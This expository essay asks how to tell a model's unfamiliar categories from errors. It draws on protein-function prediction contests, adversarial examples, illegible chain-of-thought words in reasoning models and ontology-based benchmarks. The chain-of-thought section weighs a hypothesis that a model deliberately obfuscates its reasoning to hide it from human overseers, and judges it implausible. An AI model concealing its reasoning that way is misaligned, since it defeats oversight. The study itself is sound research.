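*A critical assessment of Mus musculus gene function prediction* (Peña-Castillo, Tasan and colleagues, 2008) describes Mousefunc, a 2006 comparison of methods for predicting what mouse genes do. Nine teams predicted Gene Ontology terms for 21,603 genes. The organisers replaced the genes' names with random codes and, to test the predictions, withheld the annotations of 10% of the genes. When the best predictions were set to recover 20% of the withheld annotations, their precision averaged 41%.

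Two experienced curators then searched the literature for evidence on 36 high-scoring predictions that the database did not support.

| Verdict | Predictions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong published evidence that curators had not yet entered | 9 | *Slfn8* restrains cell growth |
| Likely, because related genes have a similar role | 12 | A little-studied gene helps to methylate proteins |
| Undecided | 6 | *Klhl12* acts in stress fibres |
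| Judged incorrect | 9 | *Grm4* regulates calcium channels |

Peña-Castillo and colleagues count the 21 of 36 cases (58%) in the first two rows as true or likely to be true. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2013) summarises this as literature support for around 60%. But only 9 of the 36 (25%) had strong published support. In the 12 "likely" cases, the evidence was too weak for an annotation under the Gene Ontology's rules. If all six undecided cases turned out to be true, the share of true or likely cases would rise to 75%.

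A prediction can also be judged "incorrect" because evidence is missing. The *Grm4* prediction was rejected because no current evidence shows that this receptor regulates calcium, although related receptors do. That is closer to "unsupported" than to "false", so even a check designed to avoid the closed-world assumption can reintroduce that assumption.

### Correcting the precision

If a tester knows what share of the apparent errors are true, correcting the precision is simple. Let *p* be the share of predictions that the database confirms, and *r* the share of the remaining predictions that are in fact true. Then

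corrected precision = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

In the example with ten proteins, *p* was 0.6 and *r* was 0.5, so the corrected precision is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Mousefunc's own figures are unsuitable for the formula because the 36 predictions were not a random sample of the apparent errors. They were the top three in each of 12 groups of Gene Ontology terms, so they were among the highest-scoring predictions, and those with lower scores are more likely to be wrong. Using *p* = 0.41 and *r* = 0.58 would raise the precision to about 75%, which is probably too high. For just 71 of the terms, the combined predictions included nearly 15,000 that were similarly novel, and the curators' result is weak evidence about most of them.

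The value of *r* also depends on the standard of proof. Counting only the nine strongly supported cases would give *r* = 0.25 and a corrected precision of 56%. With only 36 cases in the sample, a result of 58% would be compatible with a true share from about 42% to 73%, even if the sample had been random.

The figure also does not apply to features like those from ESM-2. The Mousefunc methods learned from Gene Ontology annotations, and each of their predictions was that a gene had a particular listed function. An autoencoder feature provides no such prediction until someone labels it, and the label may be wrong even if the pattern is real. To correct a score, a tester should have experts check a random sample of that model's own apparent errors, drawn at the threshold used for the score.

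### Waiting for new annotations

Testers can also collect predictions before the evidence exists and score them later. In the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), the organisers publish a large set of protein sequences and teams submit predictions by a deadline. The organisers later score the predictions on the proteins that have gained experimental annotations since the deadline through biologists' ordinary work.

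Under this procedure, a method can get credit for a correct prediction that wasn't yet in the database. It also prevents teams from fitting their predictions to the answers, as long as the answers were unknown at the deadline. But waiting settles only some of the questions. In the first round, teams could make predictions for about 47,000 proteins, and after six months only around 750 of them had suitable new annotations.

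The fourth round, CAFA4, allowed five years for new annotations to accumulate, the longest wait so far. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on 148 methods from 70 research groups, covering 46,205 proteins. Methods had clearly improved since the second round. They did less well in a new category, proteins that already had experimental annotations before the deadline and then gained more of the same general type. Method rankings were also less stable over the years for these proteins.

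That result matters for judging apparent errors, because a tester may be especially inclined to treat the entry for a partly known protein as complete. CAFA4 shows that such entries do grow, but that current methods are weaker at predicting what will be added. This may be because biologists have already recorded the functions that are easiest to infer. Consistent with this, *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) calls for methods that make better use of a protein's existing annotations.

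### When a later annotation is weak evidence

A new database entry is not always a new discovery. Gillis and Pavlidis analysed results from the first CAFA round and found that many of the most informative predictions were "post-dictions", meaning that the literature already contained the answer but curators had not yet entered it. ESM-2 was trained only on sequences, so it cannot have learned the answers from those papers, but a general language model that writes descriptions of ESM-2's features may have. The fifth CAFA round addressed this problem by also measuring performance on a strict set of unpublished annotations.

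New annotations are also an unusual sample of what remains to be found. In Mousefunc, about half of the annotations added over eight months were based on similarity to other genes or proteins, compared with 9% of the withheld ones. Many methods did worse on the new annotations. CAFA reduces this problem by asking for experimental evidence, but biologists still choose which proteins to study and which functions to test.

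Curators' choices may even depend on earlier predictions. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) describes this circularity in databases of human genetic variants. Computer predictions have influenced how people classify some variants, and developers then train and test later programs on those classifications. If curators used a model's output in the same way, the model's score would rise without independent confirmation.

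Testing many genes for the same function, whatever the database says about them, can give more balanced evidence. The third CAFA round did some of this, and its experimental screens produced annotations for hundreds of genes (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019, *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*). A good screen also provides reliable negatives. If a tested gene shows no effect, a prediction that it has the function is much more likely to be wrong than if nobody had tested it.

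A scoring rule that rewards general predictions can undo the benefits of waiting for later evidence. The first CAFA round gave credit for general terms as well as specific ones. Gillis and Pavlidis showed that a method could score 0.19 by predicting "molecular function", the top term of its hierarchy, for every protein. This is the same problem as accepting "animal" as a match for BERT's group of sea animals. A baseline that gave every protein the same list of common terms beat most of the 18 methods they examined. They also doubted that the Gene Ontology, or any similar system, was a suitable gold standard.

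### Missing facts and missing categories

Delayed scoring works for missing facts because the prediction and the later annotation use the same vocabulary. A team can predict that a protein has "protein kinase activity", and a curator can later record the same term. But if a model has found a function that the Gene Ontology has no term for, the team cannot submit it. The nearest existing term may be wrong or too broad to earn much credit.

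Curators normally add new terms only after biologists have recognised what the terms describe, so waiting for new terms may do little to explain a feature that nobody has interpreted. Someone has to propose a meaning for the feature before an experiment can confirm or reject it.

*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) describes a feature that might be an unlisted concept. Hou, Liu and Shen compared features of a larger ESM-2 model with a database of short motifs, only about 350 of which biologists have curated. This feature matched 17 separate motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end, but in only 39% of randomly chosen proteins. It seems to track something these motifs share that is broader than any one of them but narrower than "end of the chain".

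The 39% could include proteins with motifs that biologists have not yet found. The feature might instead respond to a chemical tendency that is common near the ends of proteins and has no function of its own. Laboratory tests could be used to distinguish between these explanations, but the motif database cannot.

Hou and colleagues also compared features directly with laboratory measurements, so a feature could contribute even if no database had a label for it. They used *deep mutational scans*, in which biologists make thousands of small changes to a protein and measure the effect of each. From scans of 412 protein domains, they selected 1,404 features that helped to predict how mutations affect a domain's stability. On domains not used for the selection, the typical correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.61. ESM-2 by itself reached 0.43 on the full set of domains. Stability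 is a familiar property, however, so the test shows that the features carry useful information but not that any of them is a new category.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, simulated a missing category. They used features from ESMC-6B, a newer protein model, to sort enzymes by the reactions they speed up. For each of 60 subclasses, they trained a simple classifier without that subclass's enzymes, then tested whether it could place them in the correct one of seven main classes. It was correct 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used short stretches of sequence. The features carried information about kinds of enzyme for which the classifier had seen no examples. But the classifier could only assign these enzymes to a broader class that people had already defined, so it could not discover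 that they formed a subclass of their own.

The same study lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes but have not yet been tested experimentally. The researchers found these candidates by searching existing domain annotations for words associated with enzymes, not by using the model's features, so the list starts from categories that biologists already use.

Other researchers treat unlabelled features as starting points for experiments. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that features that help predict a property but have no known function may reflect unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) reports features that mark amino acids which might help small antibodies withstand heat, though nobody had characterised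 their role.

To test whether such a feature represents a new biological category, biologists could alter the amino acids it marks in several otherwise unrelated proteins. They would need to compare the results with changes to unmarked amino acids that evolution has preserved equally well, since altering almost any well-preserved position can damage a protein. If altering the marked amino acids disrupted the same property in each protein, and the feature then picked out new proteins with that property, curators would have good grounds for adding a term. If the effects had nothing in common, the feature might still help the model predict sequences, but it would be a poor candidate for a new biological category.

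## Telling a new concept from an error

When a protein model finds a pattern that biologists haven't catalogued, they can test it by altering the protein and measuring what happens. No such experiment exists for most of what a language model learns. If a language model sorts things in an unfamiliar way, it may simply be wrong, but the tester needs a standard of correctness to judge that.

### What counts as an error

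A model could be judged wrong by the facts, by human convention, or by its own usage. A model that predicts that dolphins breathe through gills is factually wrong, however anyone uses words. A model that calls a dolphin a "fish" breaks a convention of modern English, but English speakers once called whales fish, and a model that did the same could still predict correctly where whales live and what they eat. Llama 3.1 8B, whose representations placed a dolphin among the cetaceans and then among the fish, would be wrong by its own usage if it treats cetaceans in general as mammals.

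Checking a concept against WordNet mainly tests whether it is conventional. This check can't show whether a new concept is good, because any new concept departs from convention.

Defining a concept by the model's own usage creates a different problem, because it can make error impossible. Suppose a feature activates on passages about sharks and occasionally on one about a dolphin. The dolphin activations are mistakes if the feature represents sharks, but correct if it represents "shark, or dolphin described in a certain way". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a concept covers whatever activates the feature, every odd category is correct by definition, and calling a new concept sound no longer distinguishes it from an error.

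In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a good theory of what a network's states represent must explain how those states can misrepresent. Their own theory requires that a state carry information about what it represents, and that training kept the state because carrying that information helped. They give the example of a model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game. It may develop internal states that track the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions. If one of those states indicates the wrong square for a piece, it misrepresents the board, because training selected it for tracking the real position.

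By the same reasoning, the shark feature's activity on dolphin passages is an error if it makes the model's predictions worse. If the activity helps, perhaps because writers describe both animals as a fin moving through the water, the feature represents something wider than sharks. Researchers can check this by switching the feature off on dolphin passages and measuring whether the model gets better or worse at predicting the next word. The check is imperfect because the theory depends on what helped during training, which may differ from what helps now.

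Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model's contents could be partly or fully alien, because it learned so differently from people. On their view, then, a model can have an unfamiliar concept and also misapply it.

### "Grue" and the limits of past data

Goodman invented the category "grue" to show that past observations can't settle which categories to use. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a set date, or blue and not observed before then. If the date is 1 January 2030, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the grue claim implies that the first emerald a miner digs up in 2030 will be blue.

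Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. His example uses a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before 2030, or green and not observed before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

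Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions. This explains why nobody says "grue", but it also counts against new concepts, which have no such record. Goodman allowed a new word to gain some support from related older words. That helps an unlisted concept such as "sea animal" more than an unnamed one with no obviously related words.

Testers can distinguish between rival categories by looking for cases that fit one but not the other. If every boat in a model's training photographs is on water, the model might learn "boat" or "boat-shaped thing on water". More photographs of boats on water won't show which it learned, but a photograph of a boat on a trailer will. Testers usually don't have to wait for a date to pass, as the miner with the emerald did.

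### Images that look mislabelled

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a model's answer. For example, a classifier that correctly labeled a photograph of a dog might label the altered version "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifier is often responding to a real pattern that people can't see. Before that, researchers had mostly treated such answers as malfunctions.

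They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

𝔼[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

𝔼[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

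Suppose *y* · *f*(*x*) averages 0.3 on ordinary images and an adversary can lower it by 0.5. The feature is useful, but under attack its average falls to −0.2, so it points to the wrong class on average. Researchers permit only changes that people would overlook, so whether a feature counts as robust depends partly on human eyesight. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether that is a tail or something people can't see.

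To show that the invisible patterns are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every picture looks mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They took a photograph, such as a dog, and picked a different class as a target, such as "cat".
2. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier answered "cat".
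3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on normal photographs with the correct labels.

When the researchers picked the targets at random, the new classifier got about 63% of normal photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, the target for every dog was "cat" and the target for every cat was "bird". Their online article, also called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gives an accuracy of 44% for this version.

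The 44% is more striking because, under the fixed rule, a classifier that learned from what people can see would call normal dogs "cats" and score close to zero. The new classifier must have learned mostly from the invisible alterations, and these must resemble something in real photographs of cats. A related experiment produced the same results with networks of a different design, so the alterations were not just a way of copying the first network's weights.

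The classifier's answer about the altered dog is still wrong, because the animal is a dog. But the pattern behind the answer is a good sign of cats in unaltered photographs. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote because of its watermark makes a similar mistake, since watermarks are a good sign that a banknote is real.

### Whether the invisible patterns are artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied in 2020 that these patterns might be artefacts of the way networks process images, rather than properties of the things in the photographs, even though they help with prediction. A lens flare is a familiar artefact. A viewer can use it to work out where the sun was, although there was no glowing disc in the scene. On this view, an invisible pattern could help to identify cats without being a good candidate for a concept of anything about cats.

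Some adversarial examples don't involve useful patterns at all. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in 2019, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a way to separate the two kinds. They trained four more copies of a classifier, each from different random starting weights, and averaged the copies' answers. For each altered image they then calculated

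score = *d*(original, altered) / *d̄*(original class, target class).

Here *d* is the Jensen–Shannon distance (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the copies' average answers to the two images, and *d̄* is its average for pairs of normal photographs from the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' answers to the altered dog and the original differ as much as their answers to a normal cat and a normal dog. A score near 0 means that the alteration fooled only the network under attack, which Crawford and colleagues call an *adversarial bug*.

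Bugs, the patterns that fool one network but not its copies, were fragile. The researchers flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered images slightly, as they had in training. Images from a standard attack kept their false label 95% of the time, but images designed to fool only one network returned to their original label 86% of the time. A new classifier trained on this second kind of image did not work on normal photographs. Bugs were common when the attacker could make only tiny changes, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns that the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and shared patterns probably lie on a continuous scale.

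Their method rules out the quirks of a single network, but it doesn't answer Buckner's objection. The copies all had the same design and learned from the same photographs, so an artefact of either would also score near 1. The results with different designs make an artefact of the design less likely. The photographs could still be the source, because the people who assembled CIFAR-10 might have introduced regularities when they gathered and shrank them. A further test could check whether the patterns still predict cats in photographs from other sources, resized in other ways. A pattern in cats' fur should pass this test, unlike a by-product of the original resizing.

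### Odd words in written reasoning

The second disputed case concerns the words in the reasoning that many recent language models write out before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt a problem many times and makes the successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning doesn't have to be readable. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes *reasoning tokens*, the words and word pieces that help a model reach its answer, from *reasoning text*, the English that people read in them. A word that is an error in English could still help the model reach its answer.

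OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes wrote phrases such as "vantage illusions parted". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science problems as in ordinary human text. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought …*, an article on research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reports that "watchers" usually meant human overseers, while "illusions" and "overshadow" shifted in meaning. Using "watchers" to mean something else could therefore be an error by the standard of o3's own usage, but it is unclear what would count as a wrong use of "overshadow".

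The typology sets out six possible causes, which can act together.

| Hypothesis | Why the words appear | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New language | They let the model reason more efficiently | Removing them does a lot of harm |
| By-product ("spandrel") | They happened to accompany good reasoning in rewarded attempts | Removing them does little or no harm |
| Context refresh | Filler helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought | They come in large blocks, and removing them does some harm |
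| Deliberate obfuscation | They hide the reasoning from human readers | They are more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | Nothing holds the model to ordinary English | Penalising odd language costs no performance |
| Conflicting routines | Two learned habits interfere with each other | They are more common on unusual questions |

1a3orn finds deliberate obfuscation implausible, partly because "marinade" was more common on routine science problems than in tests where a model might expect people to check its reasoning. 1a3orn also believes that penalising odd language usually reduces performance slightly. If so, drift can't be the full explanation for that language.

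For the study of new concepts, the most important distinction is between a new language and a by-product of training. Reinforcement learning can produce by-products because it assigns credit crudely. If an attempt succeeds, training makes everything in it slightly more likely, including a word that the model happened to repeat after a good step, even if the word didn't contribute to the success. The model may then repeat the word after similar steps.

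### What an efficient private code looks like

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) deliberately trained models to reason in a private code, which researchers can compare with o3's vocabulary. The code used 64 new tokens that had no meaning at first. During part of the training, the model had access to a written solution while it processed the new tokens, but only to the problem and the new tokens while it wrote the answer. Anything useful from the written solution therefore had to pass through the code. The researchers later removed the written solutions and used reinforcement learning to improve the model's choice of tokens.

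On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one model scored 90.8% with the code and used an average of 144 tokens per problem. A version trained to reason in English scored 92.6% and used 1,671 tokens, 11.6 times as many. In a separate test, shuffling the code lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so its order mattered. A model trained to answer without any written reasoning scored 85.8%, so the shuffled code was probably worse than no written reasoning.

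The private code was therefore short, and its effect depended on how the model arranged it. The long strings in o3's reasoning, which repeat "illusions" or "disclaim" ten times or more, look very different. Samples of o3's reasoning from before its safety training contain far fewer of these strings, although some words in those samples had already shifted in meaning. The repetition may therefore have a different cause from the shifts in meaning.

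Word frequencies help less than the typology suggests. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare, in a regular pattern known as Zipf's law. 1a3orn expects a new language to follow it, and Ramji and colleagues found a similar pattern in their code. But a by-product of training could also show this pattern. If training makes words more likely whenever they appear in a successful attempt, words that are already common will get the most reinforcement, and a few will become far more common than the rest.

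### The removal test and faulty software

In a comment on the typology, the AI safety researcher Jozdien favoured a version of the by-product hypothesis, in which the odd words play no part in the reasoning but the model has come to depend on them slightly. Jozdien predicted that removing them would do a little harm, and also pointed out a weakness of the removal test. A model used to these words may do worse without them simply because the text has become unfamiliar.

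In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jozdien removed the illegible parts of models' reasoning and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell, which suggests that the illegible parts had been of some use. However, when Jozdien generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, the more legible attempts were not consistently more accurate.

Some of the gibberish in the paper probably came from faulty software. Jozdien had studied R1, an open model from DeepSeek, through a service that passes requests to companies running the model. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that one of these companies had set R1 up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 science questions, with three attempts at each, but had a different company run the model.

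| | Original company | New company |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partially correct.) None of the new attempts scored above 5 for illegibility, whereas at least a fifth of the original ones had scored 7 or more. On the questions where the original reasoning had been hardest to read, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. The gibberish came from a fault in someone's server, so a tester who treated it as R1's private language would have been mistaken.

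Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims. But Jozdien pointed out that illegible reasoning might still be better for a model than no reasoning, even if legible reasoning would be better still. The new results don't rule that out, because nostalgebraist compared two sets of attempts without removing anything from either.

The results also don't explain o3's vocabulary. OpenAI runs o3 itself, and nostalgebraist describes R1's gibberish as a different phenomenon, closer to words picked at random. The by-product hypothesis fits o3's repetitive strings well. Single words used consistently, such as "watchers", are more likely to be ordinary jargon. Words such as "overshadow" are the hardest to classify, because nobody has published a removal test on them that controls for unfamiliar text.

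### Five criteria and where they go wrong

Researchers use five main criteria to argue that an odd category or word is a real concept, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

**Stability.** A concept should reappear when researchers repeat the analysis or train the model again. But accidental effects of training can also be stable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept growing over later models. OpenAI traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word spread to responses without the personality, and text containing it ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5. The pattern was stable across versions, but there was no new concept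 behind it. Researchers who rely on stability can also wrongly reject a concept, since real but rare features often disappear between training runs of an autoencoder.

**Causal use.** If a model uses a concept, changing that concept inside the model should change what the model does. Adversarial bugs pass this test easily because a tiny alteration reverses the model's answer, even though they are flaws in one network. A useful concept can fail the test if the model has another way to reach the same result. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that written reasoning grew and then shrank as models learned a task, and that trained models kept their performance without it. The reasoning had helped the models learn, but it would have seemed useless if tested only at the end of training.

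A word can have a clear meaning and still be unnecessary. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined words such as "wait" and "but" in 6,023 model responses, which had an average of 106 of these words each. Models didn't need them to reason effectively, and often reasoned more efficiently without them. If removing "illusions" from o3's reasoning didn't hurt its performance, that would be evidence against the word being part of an efficient new language, but it wouldn't prove that the word was meaningless.

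**Prediction on new data.** A sound category should support correct predictions about cases that weren't used to form it. BERT's grouping of mothers with housekeepers and nannies could pass this test, because new text from the same sources will contain the same stereotype, but it would still mislead a reader about a particular housekeeper. A sound category can also fail the test if the reference answers are incomplete, which is why the organisers of protein-function contests wait for new annotations before they score predictions.

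If a second learner can learn the concept and benefit from it, the first learner probably didn't make it up. This evidence is weaker when the learners are two models with similar training, because they can share the same oddity. That may be why "lack" shortened Gemini's answers as well as Gemma's. Success with a very different learner, such as a grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's moves, is more convincing. But people can't see the alterations in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs, so they would learn nothing from them, while a second network learned enough from them to classify normal photographs.

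**Compactness.** A good concept should make things shorter to describe. One way to measure this is to add the length of the concept's definition to the length of the data once the concept is available:

total length = *L*(concept) + *L*(data | concept).

A tester who looks only at the first term, the length of the definition, will accept some useless concepts and reject some useful ones. "Words that contain 'ace'" has a very short definition but is almost useless. "Member of the European Union" has no short definition in terms of geography or size, so its definition has to list the members. Picking out 27 of the world's 195 countries takes about 110 bits, but the same list answers many other questions, such as which countries elect members of the European Parliament and which nominate a European commissioner. Without the concept, each answer would need its own 110 bits, so the list saves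 bits from the second question onward.

The result also depends on the language the tester uses to write the definition. "Green" takes fewer words to define than "grue" in English, but more in the language of someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen". The unit of length matters too, because language models process text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's V3.2 model sometimes shortens "Dog" to "Dg" in its reasoning, which looks more efficient, but the model processes "Dog" as one token and "Dg" as two.

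Passing several tests is better than passing one, but several tests can miss the same error. Suppose "grue" describes things that are green if first observed before 2030 and blue otherwise. Until 2030, the concept would be stable, a model could use it, it would correctly predict the colour of every new emerald, and a second model could learn it. Only compactness might count against it, and how compact it is depends on the language used to define it. The tests become informative when researchers apply them to cases where the proposed concept and the most ordinary alternative make different predictions.

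### A procedure, applied to "overshadow"

The order of the tests matters because some easy checks can make the harder ones unnecessary. To find out whether "overshadow" stands for a concept in a reasoning model like o3, researchers need full access to the model's written reasoning, which only OpenAI has for o3.

1. **Choose the standard.** By the standard of English, o3 misuses the word, and no experiment is necessary. The open question is whether the word has a consistent role in the model's own usage, and whether that role helps the model get correct answers.

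2. **Check the equipment.** The researchers run the model on a second, independent set-up and confirm that its accuracy is normal. If the odd word disappears, as most of R1's gibberish did, the inquiry ends here.

3. **Look for a dull cause.** They search the training data and the rewards for anything that favours the word. They also check whether an earlier model's output taught it to this one. A cause like the one behind the goblins would make a by-product much more likely, although a word that began by accident can later become useful.

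4. **Propose a meaning and a rival.** One proposal might be that "overshadow" marks an option that the model has considered and rejected. The rival is that it appears after any long stretch of reasoning. The researchers pick new passages where the two proposals disagree, such as a long passage with no rejected option, and predict whether the word will appear. If its meaning shifts as much as The Decoder describes, the first proposal may well fail.

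5. **Edit the reasoning.** They stop the model partway through a problem, change the word in one of three ways, and let the model continue. As a control for unfamiliar text, they also delete the same number of words that the model is known not to need, perhaps "wait". Suppose the model normally gets 80% of the problems right. The invented figures below show how the results could separate four explanations.

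| Edit | By-product | Filler that gives the model more steps | Private word with an English equivalent | Possible unnamed concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "overshadow" | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Replace it with a random rare word | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Replace it with "I reject this option" | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Delete "wait" (control) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With 1,000 problems, a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. If deleting "wait" did as much harm as deleting "overshadow", the harm would probably come from the disruption rather than the loss of the word.

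6. **Try to teach what is left.** Only a word with the pattern in the last column needs this step. The English phrase may have been a bad translation, so the researchers first try other phrases, including ones that the model suggests. If all of them fail, they show people and an unrelated model many passages with the word blanked out, mixed with passages that never contained it, and give feedback on each guess. Learners who come to recognise where the word belongs in new passages have picked up a real pattern in how the model uses it. If putting the word back in those places also restores the model's accuracy, "overshadow" is a good candidate for an unnamed concept.

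## What ontology-scored benchmarks measure, and how scoring can be changed

The procedure for "overshadow" takes a lot of work for a single word, but a benchmark has to score thousands of answers automatically. Its designers therefore usually compare each answer with a key taken from an existing ontology. An answer that differs from the key loses a mark whether the model lacks the knowledge, answers in the wrong format or classifies things by a different but sound principle.

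### Questions about taxonomic relations

The simplest benchmarks turn an ontology's links into questions. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (Sun, Xin and colleagues, 2024) describes TaxoGlimpse, a benchmark that draws on ten taxonomies of things such as products, languages, diseases and species. The model can answer yes, no or "I don't know" to questions such as whether Sinitic is a type of Sino-Tibetan language. In the hard version, each incorrect parent category is a sibling of the correct one.

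GPT-4 got 92% of the hard questions right for eBay's product categories but only 65% for a biological taxonomy, where guessing would get about half. Part of the drop came from GPT-4 answering "I don't know" to 13% of the biology questions. It got about 75% of the rest right. Claude 3 Opus scored 32% on Schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling web pages, which is worse than guessing, because it declined to answer 66% of the questions. It got about 93% of the others right.

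A model can also answer correctly without knowing the taxonomy. Most models did worse on the middle levels of the biological taxonomy, then improved sharply at the last step, from species to genus. Sun and colleagues suggest that the species name reveals the genus, as with *Verbascum chaixii*, which belongs to the genus *Verbascum*.

*OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open models on 58,981 questions from 40 ontologies. Qwen2.5-72B, the best overall, answered 92.6% of multiple-choice questions about class relations correctly. When it had to write out a hierarchy, its F1 score was 0.1%. Models often failed to write the links in the required format, so the scoring program found few links to count. The 0.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model understands hierarchies.

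The answer key can also be wrong. To illustrate reasoning over an ontology, Zhang, Meng and colleagues give a chain of subclasses from the Plant Ontology in which a testa is a seed coat, a seed coat is a seed, and a seed is a plant embryo. The chain implies that a testa is a plant embryo, but the seed coat and the embryo are different parts of a seed, and the embryo grows inside the coat. A model that gave the botanically correct answer to a question built from this chain would lose a mark. Human reviewers rated over 95% of the benchmark's questions as correct, but they may have checked them against the ontology rather than botanical facts.

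*LLMs4OL* (2023), an early study of whether language models can help to build ontologies, asked models for the general type of a WordNet term. Flan-T5-Large was right between 0% and 31% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. Newer models would probably score higher, but the set-up still matters. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.6-luna build several small taxonomies. For one of them, the model's F1 was 0.92 with one method of prompting and 0.30 with another.

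### Building an ontology from text

Other benchmarks have the model produce the categories. The 2023 study grew into a yearly contest, and one task in the 2025 round was to find the parent of each type in a list, such as "car" for "sedan". *LLMs4OL 2025 Overview* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues, 2025) reports that a proposed pair counted only if it exactly matched one in the answer key. If the key had "sedan" under "car" and "car" under "vehicle", a team that put "sedan" directly under "vehicle" would get no credit for that pair, even though a sedan is a vehicle. The best F1 on each of the eleven ontologies ranged from 0.05 to 0.66.

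In another task, teams extracted terms and types from text that a language model had written from the ontology's statements. This makes the answer key fairer, because the text should contain what the key lists. It also makes the task poorly suited to finding unlisted concepts, since the text contains little beyond the ontology. For the 2026 round, scheduled for October in Bari, the LLMs4OL organisers asked teams to produce a whole ontology from raw text, including terms, types, taxonomy and other relations.

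The choice of matching rule can greatly change the score. In *End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model called OLLM to rebuild part of Wikipedia's category system. OLLM's ontology scored 0.093 when links had to match in exact wording and 0.915 when similar wording was enough. Lo and colleagues note that nobody has a quantitative definition of a good ontology, so they use the existing ontology as a stand-in.

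A more recent benchmark, *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), uses 72 survey articles about language models, each with an expert's taxonomy of the papers it covers. Current models were given the same papers and had to produce a taxonomy. The best of the main runs, by Claude Sonnet 5, had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.35, where 0 is the average for random groupings and 1 is perfect agreement with the expert.

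GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.22, partly because it divided the papers into 28 categories on average, while the experts used 14. In a smaller experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 how many categories the expert had used, and its ARI rose from 0.13 to 0.21. The difference in the number of categories therefore explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

### Image labels from WordNet

ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, takes its categories from WordNet. Its standard version has 1,000 of these categories, called synsets, and 50,000 validation images with one correct label each. By 2022, the best models matched the labels on more than 90% of the images.

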